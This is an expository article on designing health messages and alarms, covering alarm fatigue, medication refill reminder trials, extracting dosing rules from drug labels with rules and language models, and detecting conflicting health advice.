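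A sleeping patient cannot tell a broken glucose monitor from a normal glucose level, because both are silent. Engineers commonly handle this with a "heartbeat", a regular signal whose absence sets off an alarm on a separate device. A messaging system could similarly require the phone to confirm that it displayed an urgent alert, and call a relative if no confirmation arrives.

Ordinary text messages are fairly dependable. Ho, Glorioso and colleagues report in *Personalized Patient Data and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Adherence* that about 94% of texts reached the phone in the Nudge trial of prescription refill reminders. When a text bounced, the system sent up to three more. Losing about one text in 17 is tolerable for a reminder about a refill that is a week late, but not for a low-glucose alarm.

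### Habituation and alarm fatigue

A delivered message still has to catch the patient's attention. *Deceptively Simple yet Profoundly Impactful* (Suffoletto, 2024) cites a survey of 1,019 adults in the United States and Canada in which 74% said they read every text they receive and 62% said they read texts within a few minutes. Even if those answers are accurate, more than a third of people might open an alert such as "Glucose 58 mg/dL and falling" too late, so an urgent alarm needs a sound that continues until somebody responds.

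Attention also declines with experience. Habituation means that people respond less as the same kind of message is repeated, even if every message is correct and useful. Alarm fatigue instead develops when people learn from many false or unimportant alarms that an alarm seldom needs a response, so they respond slowly or not at all. In *More Than a Text Message*, Muench and Baumel (2017) warn designers about both and suggest that varying the medium, timing and source of prompts may reduce habituation. This variety does not reduce alarm fatigue, though, because the alarms are still false or unimportant.

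False alarms can outnumber real ones even when the software is rarely wrong. A glucose monitor that takes a reading every five minutes takes 288 a day. If its software catches every real low but wrongly flags 1% of normal readings, it gives about three false alarms a day. For a patient who has one real low a day, about one alarm in four is genuine. With the same software, the figure is about one in 21 for a patient who has one real low a week. In practice, errors tend to cluster because a badly placed sensor stays badly placed, so patients would hear fewer separate alarms than this. The patients in least danger therefore get the least trustworthy alarms and have the most reason to mute them.

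The same calculation applies to hospital monitors, which check several signals continuously. Setting a stricter limit reduces false alarms but also shortens the warning before a real emergency. Where a delay is safe, a better approach is to require more evidence, such as a second reading or a falling trend.

### What people understand

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models help patients understand medical information. The participants, 1,298 adults in the UK, read short stories about people with symptoms, such as a student who gets a sudden and very severe headache at the cinema. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Some had to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+).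 A control group used whatever they would normally use, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Doctors had set the correct answers beforehand.

When the researchers gave the full stories directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

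Information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because users left things out. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. A model suggested 2.21 conditions on average, about a third of them correct, and users were little better than chance at picking the right ones. In the worst example, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was told to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

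The experiment took place in 2024, and today's models are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether the people using them will do better. The participants were also role-playing, with no pain or fear of their own, and a one-line reminder leaves less room for misunderstanding than a long chat. The findings about testing may hold up better. When a second language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its successes and failures were unrelated to those of real people given the same scenarios. A developer who uses simulated patients to check whether a message is clear could get a badly misleading answer.

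People have only seconds to understand an alarm. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, studied the wording of alerts under similar time pressure, though with drones rather than patients. Their 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers and clicked on any that became critical, while a voice assistant announced problems. A briefing before each round covered either 75% or 30% of the problems to come. For one group, the assistant named problems in full, in order of appearance ("drone 3, battery low"), until its speaking time ran out. For the other, a planning program shortened or skipped alerts based on what the listener already knew.

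The program builds on a formula from linguistics that scores an utterance *u* about a problem *p* like this:

score = log *L*(*p* | *u*) − *C*(*u*)

*L* is the probability that the listener will understand which problem *u* refers to, and *C* is the cost of saying *u*, such as the time it takes. Suppose a listener who hears "battery low" has a 90% chance of thinking of the right drone. Adding the drone's number raises log *L* from about −0.11 to 0, so it is worthwhile only if the extra words cost less than about 0.11. If the listener is equally likely to think of either of two drones, adding the number raises log *L* by about 0.69.

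Participants with the planning program caught 85.8% of problems, compared with 78.5% for the other group. Almost all the benefit came in rounds with little briefing, where they caught 86.0% and the other group caught 74.5%. People correctly resolved 95.3% of the shortened alerts and 97.9% of the full ones. Measured from the start of the alert, they responded to the short ones about half a second sooner. Das and colleagues do not credit the short wording itself, because the program also changed which problems the assistant mentioned and when. It announced 94% of the problems missing from the briefing, while the fixed approach announced 38%.

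For medical alarms, dropping alerts about things the person already knows is safer than shortening the alerts that remain, because "Potassium low" without the patient's name could send a nurse to the wrong bed. The experiment also provides slight evidence of alarm fatigue. About a quarter of the fixed assistant's alerts were about problems that participants had already dealt with, and ratings of its helpfulness fell over a session of roughly 40 minutes, while ratings of the other assistant stayed level.

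### Refill reminders

Trials of refill reminders provide some of the best evidence about what patients do in response to messages, because pharmacy records track refills without relying on the patient's memory. In Nudge, Ho and colleagues enrolled 9,501 adults in Colorado who were at least seven days late in refilling a cardiovascular drug. One group received usual care. Whenever patients in the other groups were late, they received up to five texts over ten days, in one of three forms: a plain reminder, a reminder that used persuasive techniques from behavioural science, or a persuasive reminder with a simple scripted chatbot that asked about obstacles. The texts stopped when the pharmacy recorded a refill or the patient replied "DONE", which made the system a closed loop with the pharmacy record as its sensor.

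The main measure was the proportion of days covered, meaning the share of days on which the patient had a supply of the drug.

| Group | Days covered at 3 months | Days covered at 12 months | First gap (median) | Later gaps (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | 61.4% | 62.0% | 9 days | 16 days |
| Persuasive reminder | 61.1% | 62.3% | 9 days | 17 days |
| Persuasive reminder and chatbot | 61.6% | 63.0% | 10 days | 15 days |
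| Usual care | 56.2% | 60.6% | 15 days | 20 days |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the texts raised the share of days covered by about five percentage points at three months and about two at twelve. The twelve-month differences were not statistically significant once Ho and colleagues corrected for three comparisons. They added the three-month analysis after seeing how refills were timed, so it is weaker evidence than the planned twelve-month analysis. The persuasive wording and the chatbot made no visible difference. Similarly, inspirational quotations did no worse than exercise advice in the walking study by Lee, Hojjatinia and colleagues.

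Ho and colleagues suggest that the benefit faded in the way that the effects of other interventions fade. The table points to a further explanation. Coverage in the texted groups hardly changed between three and twelve months, while coverage under usual care rose by more than four points. The reminders seem to have brought forward refills that many patients would have made later anyway. Nor did the texts stop working, since later gaps were still three to five days shorter in the texted groups. (That comparison includes only patients who were late again, so it is less reliable than the one for the first gap.)

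A larger trial, ADHERE-ASCVD, presented at the 2026 congress of the European Society of Cardiology, tested whether a second reminder is worth sending. It included 20,604 adults who had often gone without their statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Within 14 days, 14.4% of those who received a new reminder had refilled the prescription, compared with 12.0% of the rest. At that rate, the health system has to send about 42 reminders to get one extra refill, and about five in six of the patients who refilled after a reminder would have done so without it.

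Kaiser Permanente's *Digital reminders increase statin prescription refills* (2026) explains that everyone in the trial, including the control group, also got the pharmacy's standard reminder. The 2.4 points are therefore the effect of one additional message. Among patients who still had not refilled after two weeks, 13.0% of those sent a second reminder went on to refill, compared with 10.4% of those not sent one. The second message worked about as well as the first, so there was no sign of habituation with so few messages. Epocrates notes that the trial measured refills rather than tablets swallowed, and left out people on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for those over 65. The researchers are still following patients to see whether the gains last a year.

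### Prompts several times a day

More frequent messages appear to wear off sooner. In the first HeartSteps trial, which followed 44 adults for six weeks, an app chose at random up to five times a day between suggesting a walk, suggesting a break from sitting, and sending nothing. The researchers counted steps over the next half hour. The effect of the suggestions was largest at the start and shrank over the weeks. Habituation is a likelier explanation than alarm fatigue, because the suggestions were not false alarms. A very small pilot with adolescents, *A Theory-Informed, Personalized mHealth Intervention for Adolescents (Mobile App for Physical Activity)*, had a similar pattern. Heart rate half an hour after a message was higher than usual in the second week, but not in the third.

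HeartSteps II extended the design to a year. Its protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, describes an app that randomises walking suggestions and morning motivational messages for every participant throughout the trial. People who lose interest are hard to study in such a long trial. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* analyses ten HeartSteps II participants, chosen partly because less than 40% of their data were missing, which excluded anyone who had tired of the prompts and stopped wearing the tracker.

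Prompts can look more effective in short studies. *Earinter* (Fang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used earbuds to detect chewing and played a spoken prompt when the wearer ate too fast, with a minimum interval between prompts. Over 13 days, 14 people chewed more before each swallow and ate more slowly, and some of the change seemed to persist on days without prompts. The timing was excellent because the wearer could act on the prompt with the next mouthful. But a study of less than two weeks ends before the point at which the adolescents' response had disappeared.

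### Why reviews report larger effects

Suffoletto's review of meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier trials, is much more encouraging than Nudge. It reports small to moderate benefits for physical activity, weight, smoking, drinking and taking medicines. In one analysis of 16 trials with 2,742 chronically ill patients, texts multiplied the odds of taking medicines as prescribed by 2.11. If half of the patients would have done so anyway, the texts raised the share to about 68%, a gain of 18 percentage points, compared with about two in Nudge.

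Part of the gap comes from when researchers stop measuring. Ho and colleagues note that earlier studies of tailored messages typically lasted 30 to 90 days. Nudge would have counted as a success if its planned outcome had been the result at three months.

Results also depend on how researchers measure adherence. Someone who gets a daily text about their tablets knows which answer the researchers want, so self-reports tend to overstate the intervention's effect. Pharmacy records avoid this problem, although a patient can collect a drug and not take it.

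A reminder will also look more effective if control patients receive no reminders than if they receive the ones pharmacies already send. Control patients received pharmacy reminders in ADHERE-ASCVD and may have received them in Nudge. Many trials recruit volunteers, who are presumably more willing to act on texts. Nudge included every eligible patient who did not opt out, so it reached people who would never have signed up.

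Counting positive trials can also mislead. Suffoletto cites a review of text messages for adolescents with HIV in which five of seven trials had a positive result. The pooled difference in adherence was 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.17, so the true difference could easily be zero.

The messages themselves may explain some of the difference. Ho and colleagues point to an earlier trial with better results, which sent brief texts about once a week over a longer period instead of waiting until a patient was late. Reminders probably increase adherence, but a health system that sends them to everyone should expect a gain of a few percentage points, not 18.

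### From action to health

In Nudge, better adherence did not measurably reduce emergency visits, hospital stays or deaths. The groups differed only slightly in how many days patients had their drugs, so a large difference in these outcomes was unlikely.

A digital letter had a stronger effect on treatment in EMAIL-HF, a Danish trial that the European Society of Cardiology also reported in 2026. The researchers searched national registers for people with heart failure who were not taking an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug proven to help the condition. They randomly assigned 5,996 of these people to usual care or to a letter offering a phone consultation with a specialist. Within six months, 18.6% of the letter group had started the drug, compared with 8.2% of the usual-care group. But 13.0% of the letter group died or went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 14.0% under usual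 care, a difference that could be due to chance (*P* = 0.276).

The letter led about 10 more people in every 100 to start treatment, so it could not help the other 90. If the extra patients had the same 14% risk as everyone else, the drug would have had to prevent about two-thirds of their hospital stays and deaths to lower the overall rate by one percentage point. To detect a difference that small reliably, the trial would have needed roughly 19,000 people in each group instead of 3,000. A messaging trial that finds no health effect is therefore weak evidence that the treatment or the message is useless, but a higher refill rate does not prove that patients had fewer heart attacks either.

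### Silence and refusal

The model by Pulick and colleagues assigns zero to both missed and refused messages, but the two need different responses. The system can resend a missed message or try another channel, whereas repeating a message the patient has refused will at best annoy them.

Patients' replies roughly separate the two. *Engagement With Text Messaging Improves Cardiovascular Medication Adherence* (Shore-Plavec, Zucker and colleagues, 2025) divided the 6,948 texted patients in Nudge by how they had responded.

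| Response to the texts | Patients | First gap (median) | Days covered over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 3,686 (53%) | 16 days | 55.9% |
| "STOP" | 456 (7%) | 8 days | 67.5% |
| "DONE" or a number for the chatbot | 1,963 (28%) | 7 days | 72.1% |
| Anything else | 843 (12%) | 7 days | 70% |

People who replied "STOP" had their drugs available on far more days than people who did not reply. They had refused only the texts, and some may have found the reminders unnecessary. An algorithm that treats "STOP" as a sign of poor adherence would target the wrong patients.

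The paper's title overstates this evidence. Patients sent "DONE" because they had already refilled, so the refill caused those replies. People who answer texts may also be generally more organised. Shore-Plavec and colleagues accept that the analysis cannot establish cause and effect.

When patients don't respond to a reminder, it is still hard to know why. In ADHERE-ASCVD, switching non-responders to a different channel worked no better than using the same one again. If most of them had overlooked their email, a text should have reached more of them, so the channel was probably not the main obstacle. Letting patients reply with options such as "not now", "side effects" or "too expensive" would give the system more information than sending another reminder.

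### How often, and when

The evidence supports a few practical rules but no ideal number of messages, and Muench and Baumel conclude that more is "not necessarily better". For a refill, a reminder when the patient is late and a second about two weeks later both seem worthwhile, since they cost little and each produces a small gain. For suggestions that could go out several times a day, the fading effect in HeartSteps is a reason to start with few and watch the response. Suffoletto's review gives no general rule, because more frequent texts did better in trials on drinking and depression but frequency made no difference in the 16 medication trials.

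Limits on how often messages are sent should not apply to emergencies. If nobody responds to a low-glucose alarm, it should sound again and then alert somebody else. To make these alarms less of a burden, designers should reduce the number of false ones.

Muench and Baumel recommend timing prompts around people's daily activities rather than the clock, so that they arrive when people can act, and letting people change the times. Such timing is hard to get right. Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, encourages them to brush their teeth, and a prompt at 7.30 is useless to someone who finished brushing at 7.10. Participants in its 70-day trial gave their usual morning and evening brushing times for weekdays and weekends. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (2026) explains that the app scheduled its prompts directly from those stated times. *SigmaScheduling*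 (2025) compares scheduling methods against the actual brushing times recorded by 68 participants' electronic toothbrushes, with the aim of making the decision about each prompt before the person brushes.

All 79 people in the first Oralytics trial received the app, according to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024). Randomising the prompts can show how a prompt affects brushing, but without a group that had no app, the trial cannot show how much the whole programme improves it. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, planned a second trial with a control group for 2025.

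Repeating a reminder also carries a risk, which depends on the reminder's purpose. A patient can ignore a second text about a refill if the bottle is already full, but one who took the evening tablet and forgot to tap "done" may get another reminder an hour later and take a second tablet. Before repeating a dose reminder, the software needs to check how far apart the doses must be and whether a missed one should be taken late or skipped.

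## Turning an instruction into something a program can check

Labels usually give the minimum time between doses as a phrase, such as "at least 6 hours apart". That phrase must be converted into a number and a rule before software can use it to compare two dose times. Other instructions need the same conversion before a program can check a message against them.

### The parts of an instruction

Suppose a patient is told to "take two tablets every six hours with food if the pain comes back." A program that misses "two" cannot detect an overdose. If it misses "every six hours", it cannot detect an early dose, and if it misses "if the pain comes back", it will remind a patient who feels well to take a painkiller. A program that also records that the tablets are for pain can flag when a second doctor adds another painkiller.

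Recognising that a sentence gives advice is much easier than recovering these details. In *Detecting Health Advice in Medical Research Literature*, Li, Wang and Yu (2021) trained a classifier on 6,000 sentences to distinguish strong advice, weak advice and no advice, and it reached an F1 score of 0.93. But "Take aspirin" and "Avoid aspirin" are both strong advice, so this label is little help in judging whether a message is safe.

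An *advice tuple* is a machine-readable form of one piece of advice, with slots for action, object, subtype (a narrower kind of the object), quantity, condition, time and effect. It comes from *Preclude*, the conflict detector by Preum and colleagues. The two messages to the patient who takes warfarin would look like this:

| Slot | "Eat more leafy greens" | "Keep your vitamin K intake steady from week to week" |
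|---|---|---|
| Action | Eat | Keep steady |
| Object | Vegetables | Vitamin K |
| Subtype | Leafy greens | Blank |
| Quantity | More than now | The usual amount |
| Condition | Blank (the reader has diabetes) | Blank (the reader takes warfarin) |
| Time | Blank | Week to week |
| Effect | Blank | Blank (warfarin keeps working as intended) |

A human reader would fill in the words in brackets from context. Both quantities depend on the patient's current diet, which neither message mentions. The two objects also have no words in common, so a program needs a table of nutrients to discover that they are related.

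Blank slots are common even in advice for professionals. *Devils Are in the Details* (Li and Yu, 2022) examined 100 sentences of clinical advice from medical papers. All named a treatment, but only 58 named who should receive it, 25 gave a reason, and 3 identified who should carry it out. A program has to treat a blank as "unknown", not as "no limit". A missing condition can also make compatible advice seem to conflict. In a pair of examples from *Detecting and Addressing Adverse Dependencies*, the caffeine limit is 200 mg a day during pregnancy and 400 mg for most healthy adults, and the two limits would contradict each other without the words "during pregnancy".

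A program can't check whether someone's vitamin K intake is "steady" until somebody defines the word in numbers. *Can Personal Requirements Become Supervision for Planning?* (2026) defines it for the meal plans of a person on warfarin as staying within 50% of their usual intake each day and within 20% on average over the week. For someone who usually gets 100 micrograms, that means 50 to 150 on any day and a weekly average of 80 to 120. An extra cup of raw spinach, with 145 micrograms, would break the daily limit. A designer has to choose these percentages, and a clinician might reasonably choose others.

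In *Clinical Intent Extraction*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) designed a more detailed record for instructions in clinical notes. It stores frequency and duration separately, and adds the authority behind the instruction (a proposal, a plan, an order or one of several options) and its strength, which can be "conditional" or "prohibited". For the instruction "Start warfarin 5 mg daily for atrial fibrillation; hold for INR above 3.5", the record lists an order to start warfarin, daily, because of an irregular heartbeat, with a high INR as the condition for stopping. A monitoring program could act on that condition directly. But the record has no slot for the 5 mg, which appears only in the copy of the original wording that every record includes. The older tuple would suit an overdose check better because it has a slot for quantity.

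### Medical temporal constraints

A *medical temporal constraint* is a rule in an instruction about when, how often or how far apart something must be done. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2023) introduced the term with *ActSafe*, a prototype that predicts when a patient is about to break such a rule, and sorted the rules into seven types. The last column of the table gives the number of each type in the leaflets for drugs prescribed to 35 people with several chronic diseases.

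| Type | Label wording | Form | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gap from an activity | "30 minutes before a meal" (Protonix) | number, unit, before/after, activity | 52 |
| Frequency | "three times daily" (Wellbutrin) | number of times in a unit | 32 |
| Interval between doses | "at least 6 hours apart" (Wellbutrin) | number, unit, apart | 6 |
| Order relative to an activity | "Do not take a dose before exercise" (Singulair) | before/after, activity | 53 |
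| Clock limit | "before 9 AM" (prednisone) | before/after, clock time | 1 |
| Consistency | "same time each day" (Zocor) | at, time, each, unit | 95 |
| Time of day | "in the morning" (prednisone) | in, part of the day | 16 |

The forms in the third column make up a context-free grammar, a set of rules for building expressions from permitted pieces. The grammar can join several constraints or put "not" in front of one. Once a rule is in this form, a program can test it with simple arithmetic on times *t*:

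- doses at least 6 hours apart: *t*(next dose) − *t*(last dose) ≥ 6 hours
- on an empty stomach: |*t*(dose) − *t*(meal)| ≥ 2 hours
- same time each day: |*t*(dose) − *t*(agreed time)| ≤ 15 minutes

The label wording doesn't include the two hours or the 15 minutes. Seegmiller and colleagues took the two hours from the US National Institute on Aging, which defines an empty stomach as at least two hours before or after eating, and set the 15 minutes themselves.

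The grammar also has no symbol for "at least" or "at most". *ActSafe* treats "2 hours before breakfast" as a minimum, so it flags any dose within two hours before the meal. The label for Starlix, a diabetes drug, instead gives a range of "1-30 minutes before each main meal". If a program stored this as "30 minutes before a meal" and applied the same test, it would flag a correct dose 20 minutes before dinner and accept one two hours before. The grammar can't represent conditions either, such as the Singulair rule applying only to people who already take the drug daily for asthma or allergies.

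### How *ActSafe* predicts a mistake

*ActSafe* first finds the constraints in a drug leaflet. It generates every constraint the grammar allows, splits each into words, and looks for those words in the same order in the text, ignoring any other words in between. From a sentence about pravastatin, a cholesterol drug, it can extract both "1 hour before" and "4 hours after" taking certain other medicines. It needs to do this only once per prescription.

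In a test on five of the seven types, the F1 scores ranged from 0.96 to 0.99, though the paper's introduction gives a lower figure of at most 0.87. The test was lenient because a match needed only the right type of constraint, and the team had developed both the grammar and the matching method on the same leaflets. Even so, the program missed "once daily when you wake up", which readers would understand as "after waking".

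The second step is to predict what the patient will do. *ActSafe* divides the past three weeks into 1,008 half-hour windows and marks those in which the patient ate, slept or took medicine. A neural network, trained separately for each patient, then predicts how many windows remain until the next meal or dose. The data came from 28 people with cardiovascular disease who were supposed to take a blood pressure drug, an ACE inhibitor, on an empty stomach at the same time each day. For about eight weeks, their phones and Bluetooth pill bottles recorded what they did.

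Seegmiller and colleagues report that the network's error was 51% lower on average than that of three simpler methods. The error was still large, at 38.4 half-hour windows (about 19 hours) for the next dose. This measure, the root mean square error, gives extra weight to big misses, so skipped days and gaps in the records probably account for much of the error.

In the last step, about 30 hand-written rules compare the predicted times with the constraints. The system predicted broken meal gaps with an F1 score of 0.74, compared with 0.08 for ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method. Its F1 score was 0.98 for the same-time rule and averaged 0.86 over both.

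The 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because ARIMA also scored 0.98 on that rule. Forecasts that are often wrong by hours can score this well on a 15-minute window only if nearly every case has the same answer. Most likely the patients seldom took the tablet within 15 minutes of the agreed time, so a program that predicted a violation every day would nearly always have been right, but useless as a warning. The paper treats a false prediction as harmless because the patient "simply receives an extra reminder", but many needless reminders can cause alarm fatigue. The meal-gap result is better evidence that predicting behaviour helps.

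*ActSafe* has not been tried with patients as a working reminder system. It calls for the patient and a clinician to review every extracted constraint before the program relies on it.

### Showing a language model a few examples

Leaflets phrase the same rule in many ways, and word matching works poorly on new phrasing, so the same group tried GPT-3, an early large language model, in *The Scope of In-Context Learning for the Extraction of Medical Temporal Constraints* (2023). They collected 836 passages containing 1,051 constraints from FDA drug labels, patient leaflets and clinical notes. Each prompt included 20 solved examples, a technique called in-context learning because the model learns from the prompt without further training.

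Asking for every constraint at once in a short prompt gave an F1 score of 0.12. A longer prompt with an explanation of the grammar gave 0.17, and asking about each type of constraint separately gave 0.59. Much of the difference was due to format, since only 29% of the answers to the short prompt followed the grammar, compared with 99% of the answers to the separate questions.

Hand-written rules, which only had to name the type of constraint, scored 0.63 on the patient leaflets that had guided their design, 0.43 on the FDA labels and 0.01 on the clinical notes. GPT-3 scored between 0.59 and 0.65 on all three. The result on the notes exaggerates GPT-3's advantage. The notes express timing in Latin abbreviations such as "b.i.d." (twice a day), and the researchers had created the correct answers by searching for eight of these abbreviations, so eight more rules would have solved that part of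 the test.

GPT-3's mistakes were also more worrying than a missed rule. Seegmiller and colleagues examined 60 of them, ten for each of six types, and classed 43% as hallucinations, or constraints that the text did not contain. The model extracted "same time each day" from "One tablet daily or as directed by a physician". Elsewhere it turned "in the morning and at noon" into doses 12 hours apart, which would move the second dose from noon to the evening.

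### What newer models get wrong

Apartsin and Aperstein gave five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, 600 passages from clinical notes and consultations. For each passage, the models had to fill in four slots: action, type, authority and strength. They got all four right in 18% to 35% of cases. Some errors came from confusing "start" with "continue", which are often impossible to tell apart in a short passage because the answer depends on what the patient took before. When start, adjust and continue counted as one action, the scores rose to between 38% and 47%. Some of the remaining errors may be matters of opinion, since the main annotator was a computer science student and a second annotator often disagreed about authority.

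The three models that helped build the dataset agreed about timing around 90% of the time, but when a person checked a sample of 300 records, the timing was right in only 45%. All three models tended to supply a time where the note gave none. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a slot is correct, because they can make the same mistake.

The models made the opposite mistake with conditions. When they had to find the instructions in a whole note, they stated the condition correctly in about 66% of cases and left it out in most of the others. Without its condition, an instruction such as "hold the metoprolol if the pressure drops" becomes an order to stop a heart drug.

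### Rules, trained networks and language models compared

Haaker, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Approaches for extracting daily dosage from free-text prescription signatures in heart failure*, compared five methods on nearly 30,000 directions from one US health system. Each method had to work out the daily dose and how long to take it. Three of the methods show the main differences:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Running time | Cost |
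|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules (RxSig) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 4 minutes | None |
| Trained neural network | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 34 minutes | None |
| Language model (GPT-4o) | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 210 minutes | $25 |

GPT-4o extracted more doses, but 179 of them were wrong, compared with 71 for the rules. It read "take 1/2 tablet (50 mg) by mouth every day" as 25 mg, apparently halving the 50 mg that was already the dose for half a tablet. To guard against such errors, RxSig removes everything it recognises and, if any numbers other than dates remain, marks the direction as unparsed so that a person can read it. One of the researchers wrote RxSig, though for opioid prescriptions and before this study began.

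The cost difference matters less for a messaging app than for a hospital with millions of old records. GPT-4o took about five seconds and cost about one cent per distinct direction, and an app needs to process each new prescription only once.

The trained network's poor score may reflect the limited computing power available to tune it. Trained components can work well when combined with rules. *Automatic Posology Structuration* (Bobkova, Zanella-Calzada and colleagues, 2025) tested such a combination on French dosage instructions. It got every field right in 85% of cases, about the same as a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Flash (84%). The two systems made different mistakes. The first missed *si besoin* ("if needed"), while Gemini read two capsules in the morning and evening as two capsules once a day. Passing a sentence to Gemini only when the first system's confidence was low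 raised accuracy to 91%. The test had 129 sentences, so the gain amounts to about eight sentences.

People can inspect a hand-written rule before anyone uses it, although a long list of rules becomes hard to follow. They cannot read a neural network's weights in the same way, and a language model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer. A reviewer has to check the output of either method, which is much easier when the filled slots appear next to the original words.

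### Hard directions

"Don't exercise on an empty stomach" means that the reader should eat first, though it mentions neither eating nor a time. The two-hour definition from drug labels would be a poor choice here, since someone who had lunch three hours ago can probably go for a walk. The condition slot should therefore hold "empty stomach" until somebody chooses a number of hours that suits exercise.

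Amounts can be vague or contradictory. *Structuring medication signeturs as a language regression task* gives the examples "take 1-3 pills a day" and "take 1 pill a day. Take 2 pills a day". The second can arise when a doctor adds a new direction without deleting the standard one. A program should store the first as a range and send the second back to the prescriber, because choosing either number would be a guess. The same paper notes that nobody can resolve "as directed" without the patient's records. The safe output in that case is a blank slot and a request for information.

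One line can also hold several instructions. "No driving for one month. Avoid alcohol while taking this medication" becomes two records in Apartsin and Aperstein's scheme, because the bans end at different times. Combining doses can lose information. *Customizing Open Source LLMs for Quantitative Medication Attribute Extraction* (2025) prompts a model to add up split doses, so one tablet in the morning and half at night become 1.5 a day. That total is right for checking a daily maximum, but a reminder app also needs the two separate doses.

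Matching a word to the right database entry can be just as difficult. *Medication counseling with large language models* (2026) describes a program that checks a pharmacy customer's allergies and illnesses against a database. When a word such as "starch" had several possible matches, including potato and corn starch, the language model sometimes took the first or chose none. The developers added tools for looking up similar terms.

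Translation can also introduce errors. The English word "once" is spelled like the Spanish word for eleven, so a Spanish speaker could read a label that mixes the languages as an instruction to take eleven tablets a day. Software can avoid this by storing "1 time per day" and producing the Spanish phrase *una vez al día* from the stored values. It still has to extract those values correctly from the original language, and most of the evidence on extraction is from English. *ActSafe*'s grammar works only in English, and Haaker and colleagues removed 56 directions in other languages before their comparison.

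### Does a program need the structured form?

A current language model can answer "I took two at noon, can I have another?" without first filling in slots, but it may approve a dose that the rules forbid. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, where the correct answer was yes, no, or that the question lacked necessary information. The models were right 45% to 62% of the time and approved 14% to 61% of the forbidden doses. GPT-4o-mini accepted 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day because the total stayed within 4,000 mg, although the limit for a single dose was 1,000 mg.

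The newest model in the test, GPT-5.6-terra, approved 15% of the forbidden doses and got 55% of all the questions right. Giving it the drug facts raised its accuracy to 67% but left the false approvals unchanged. A reminder to check doses, times and missing details made all eight models more cautious, sometimes too cautious. With the reminder, GPT-5.4-mini approved none of the forbidden doses, but its accuracy fell to 31%. Stronger models released since then may do better.

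A simple rule-based checker did far worse, so these results do not show that structure works better. The checker could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of those right. Reading the question is the hard part. Checking the limits is easy once the program has the tablets' strength, their number and the times they were taken. A sensible design would have a language model extract these details, the patient confirm them ("You took 650 mg at 8.00?") and ordinary code do the arithmetic. Kousar and colleagues did not test this combination.

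The stronger argument for structured rules is that people can correct them. If a pharmacist changes a wrong interval from four hours to six, every later check will use six. A model that rereads the label each time may repeat its mistake or give a different answer to the same question. A structured rule can also include a note on where it came from. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), one generated rule accepts a request for a medical service only if the request is marked "stat", the highest priority. According to the rule's notes, this condition comes from a line in the test software and is not supported by the written policy. A reviewer who reads the notes can remove the rule before it blocks a routine request.

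A program can also pass structured rules to a solver, which searches for a plan that satisfies them all. The meal planner in *Can Personal Requirements Become Supervision for Planning?* adjusts the portions in a proposed menu by minimising

Σ |*g*ᵢ − *t*ᵢ| ÷ max(*t*ᵢ, 1) + Σ λⱼ*s*ⱼ

Here *t*ᵢ is the proposed weight of food *i* in grams, *g*ᵢ is the adjusted weight, and *s*ⱼ is the amount by which the plan breaks rule *j*. The penalty λⱼ ranges from 100 for a minor rule to 100,000 for a critical one. The solver therefore changes the menu as little as possible while strongly favouring plans that keep the important rules.

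Suppose a menu for the person who usually gets 100 micrograms of vitamin K includes half a cup of boiled collards, which contains 530 micrograms. The solver can normally halve or double a portion but not replace the food. Half the collards still contain 265 micrograms, 115 over the daily limit of 150 before counting any other food. The solver will return a menu anyway, because rules can be broken at a high penalty, so the software has to check *s*ⱼ before sending the menu. The planner does not score rules about when to take medicines, because a menu does not record when the patient takes the tablets.

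## When two pieces of advice conflict

Once a program can extract the action, object and condition from each message, it can compare messages. Two pieces of advice conflict when one person cannot safely follow both, even if each is correct alone. Gatto, Basak and Preum (2022) give an example about aspirin in *Scope of Pre-trained Language Models for Detecting Conflicting Health Information*. One source recommends aspirin after a heart attack because it helps prevent blood clots. Another warns that it can increase the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. Both are right, but someone who has had a heart attack and takes warfarin needs a doctor to decide what to do.

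### Contradictions and disagreements between sources

Two statements contradict each other when they cannot both be true. Computer scientists have studied contradiction for longer than they have studied conflicting advice, and have large collections of examples to train programs on. For one widely used collection, MNLI, annotators read a sentence and wrote another that was "definitely incorrect" about the same situation. The two statements about aspirin would not count as a contradiction. A contradiction can also be harmless to patients, as when two websites disagree about how a drug works but recommend the same dose.

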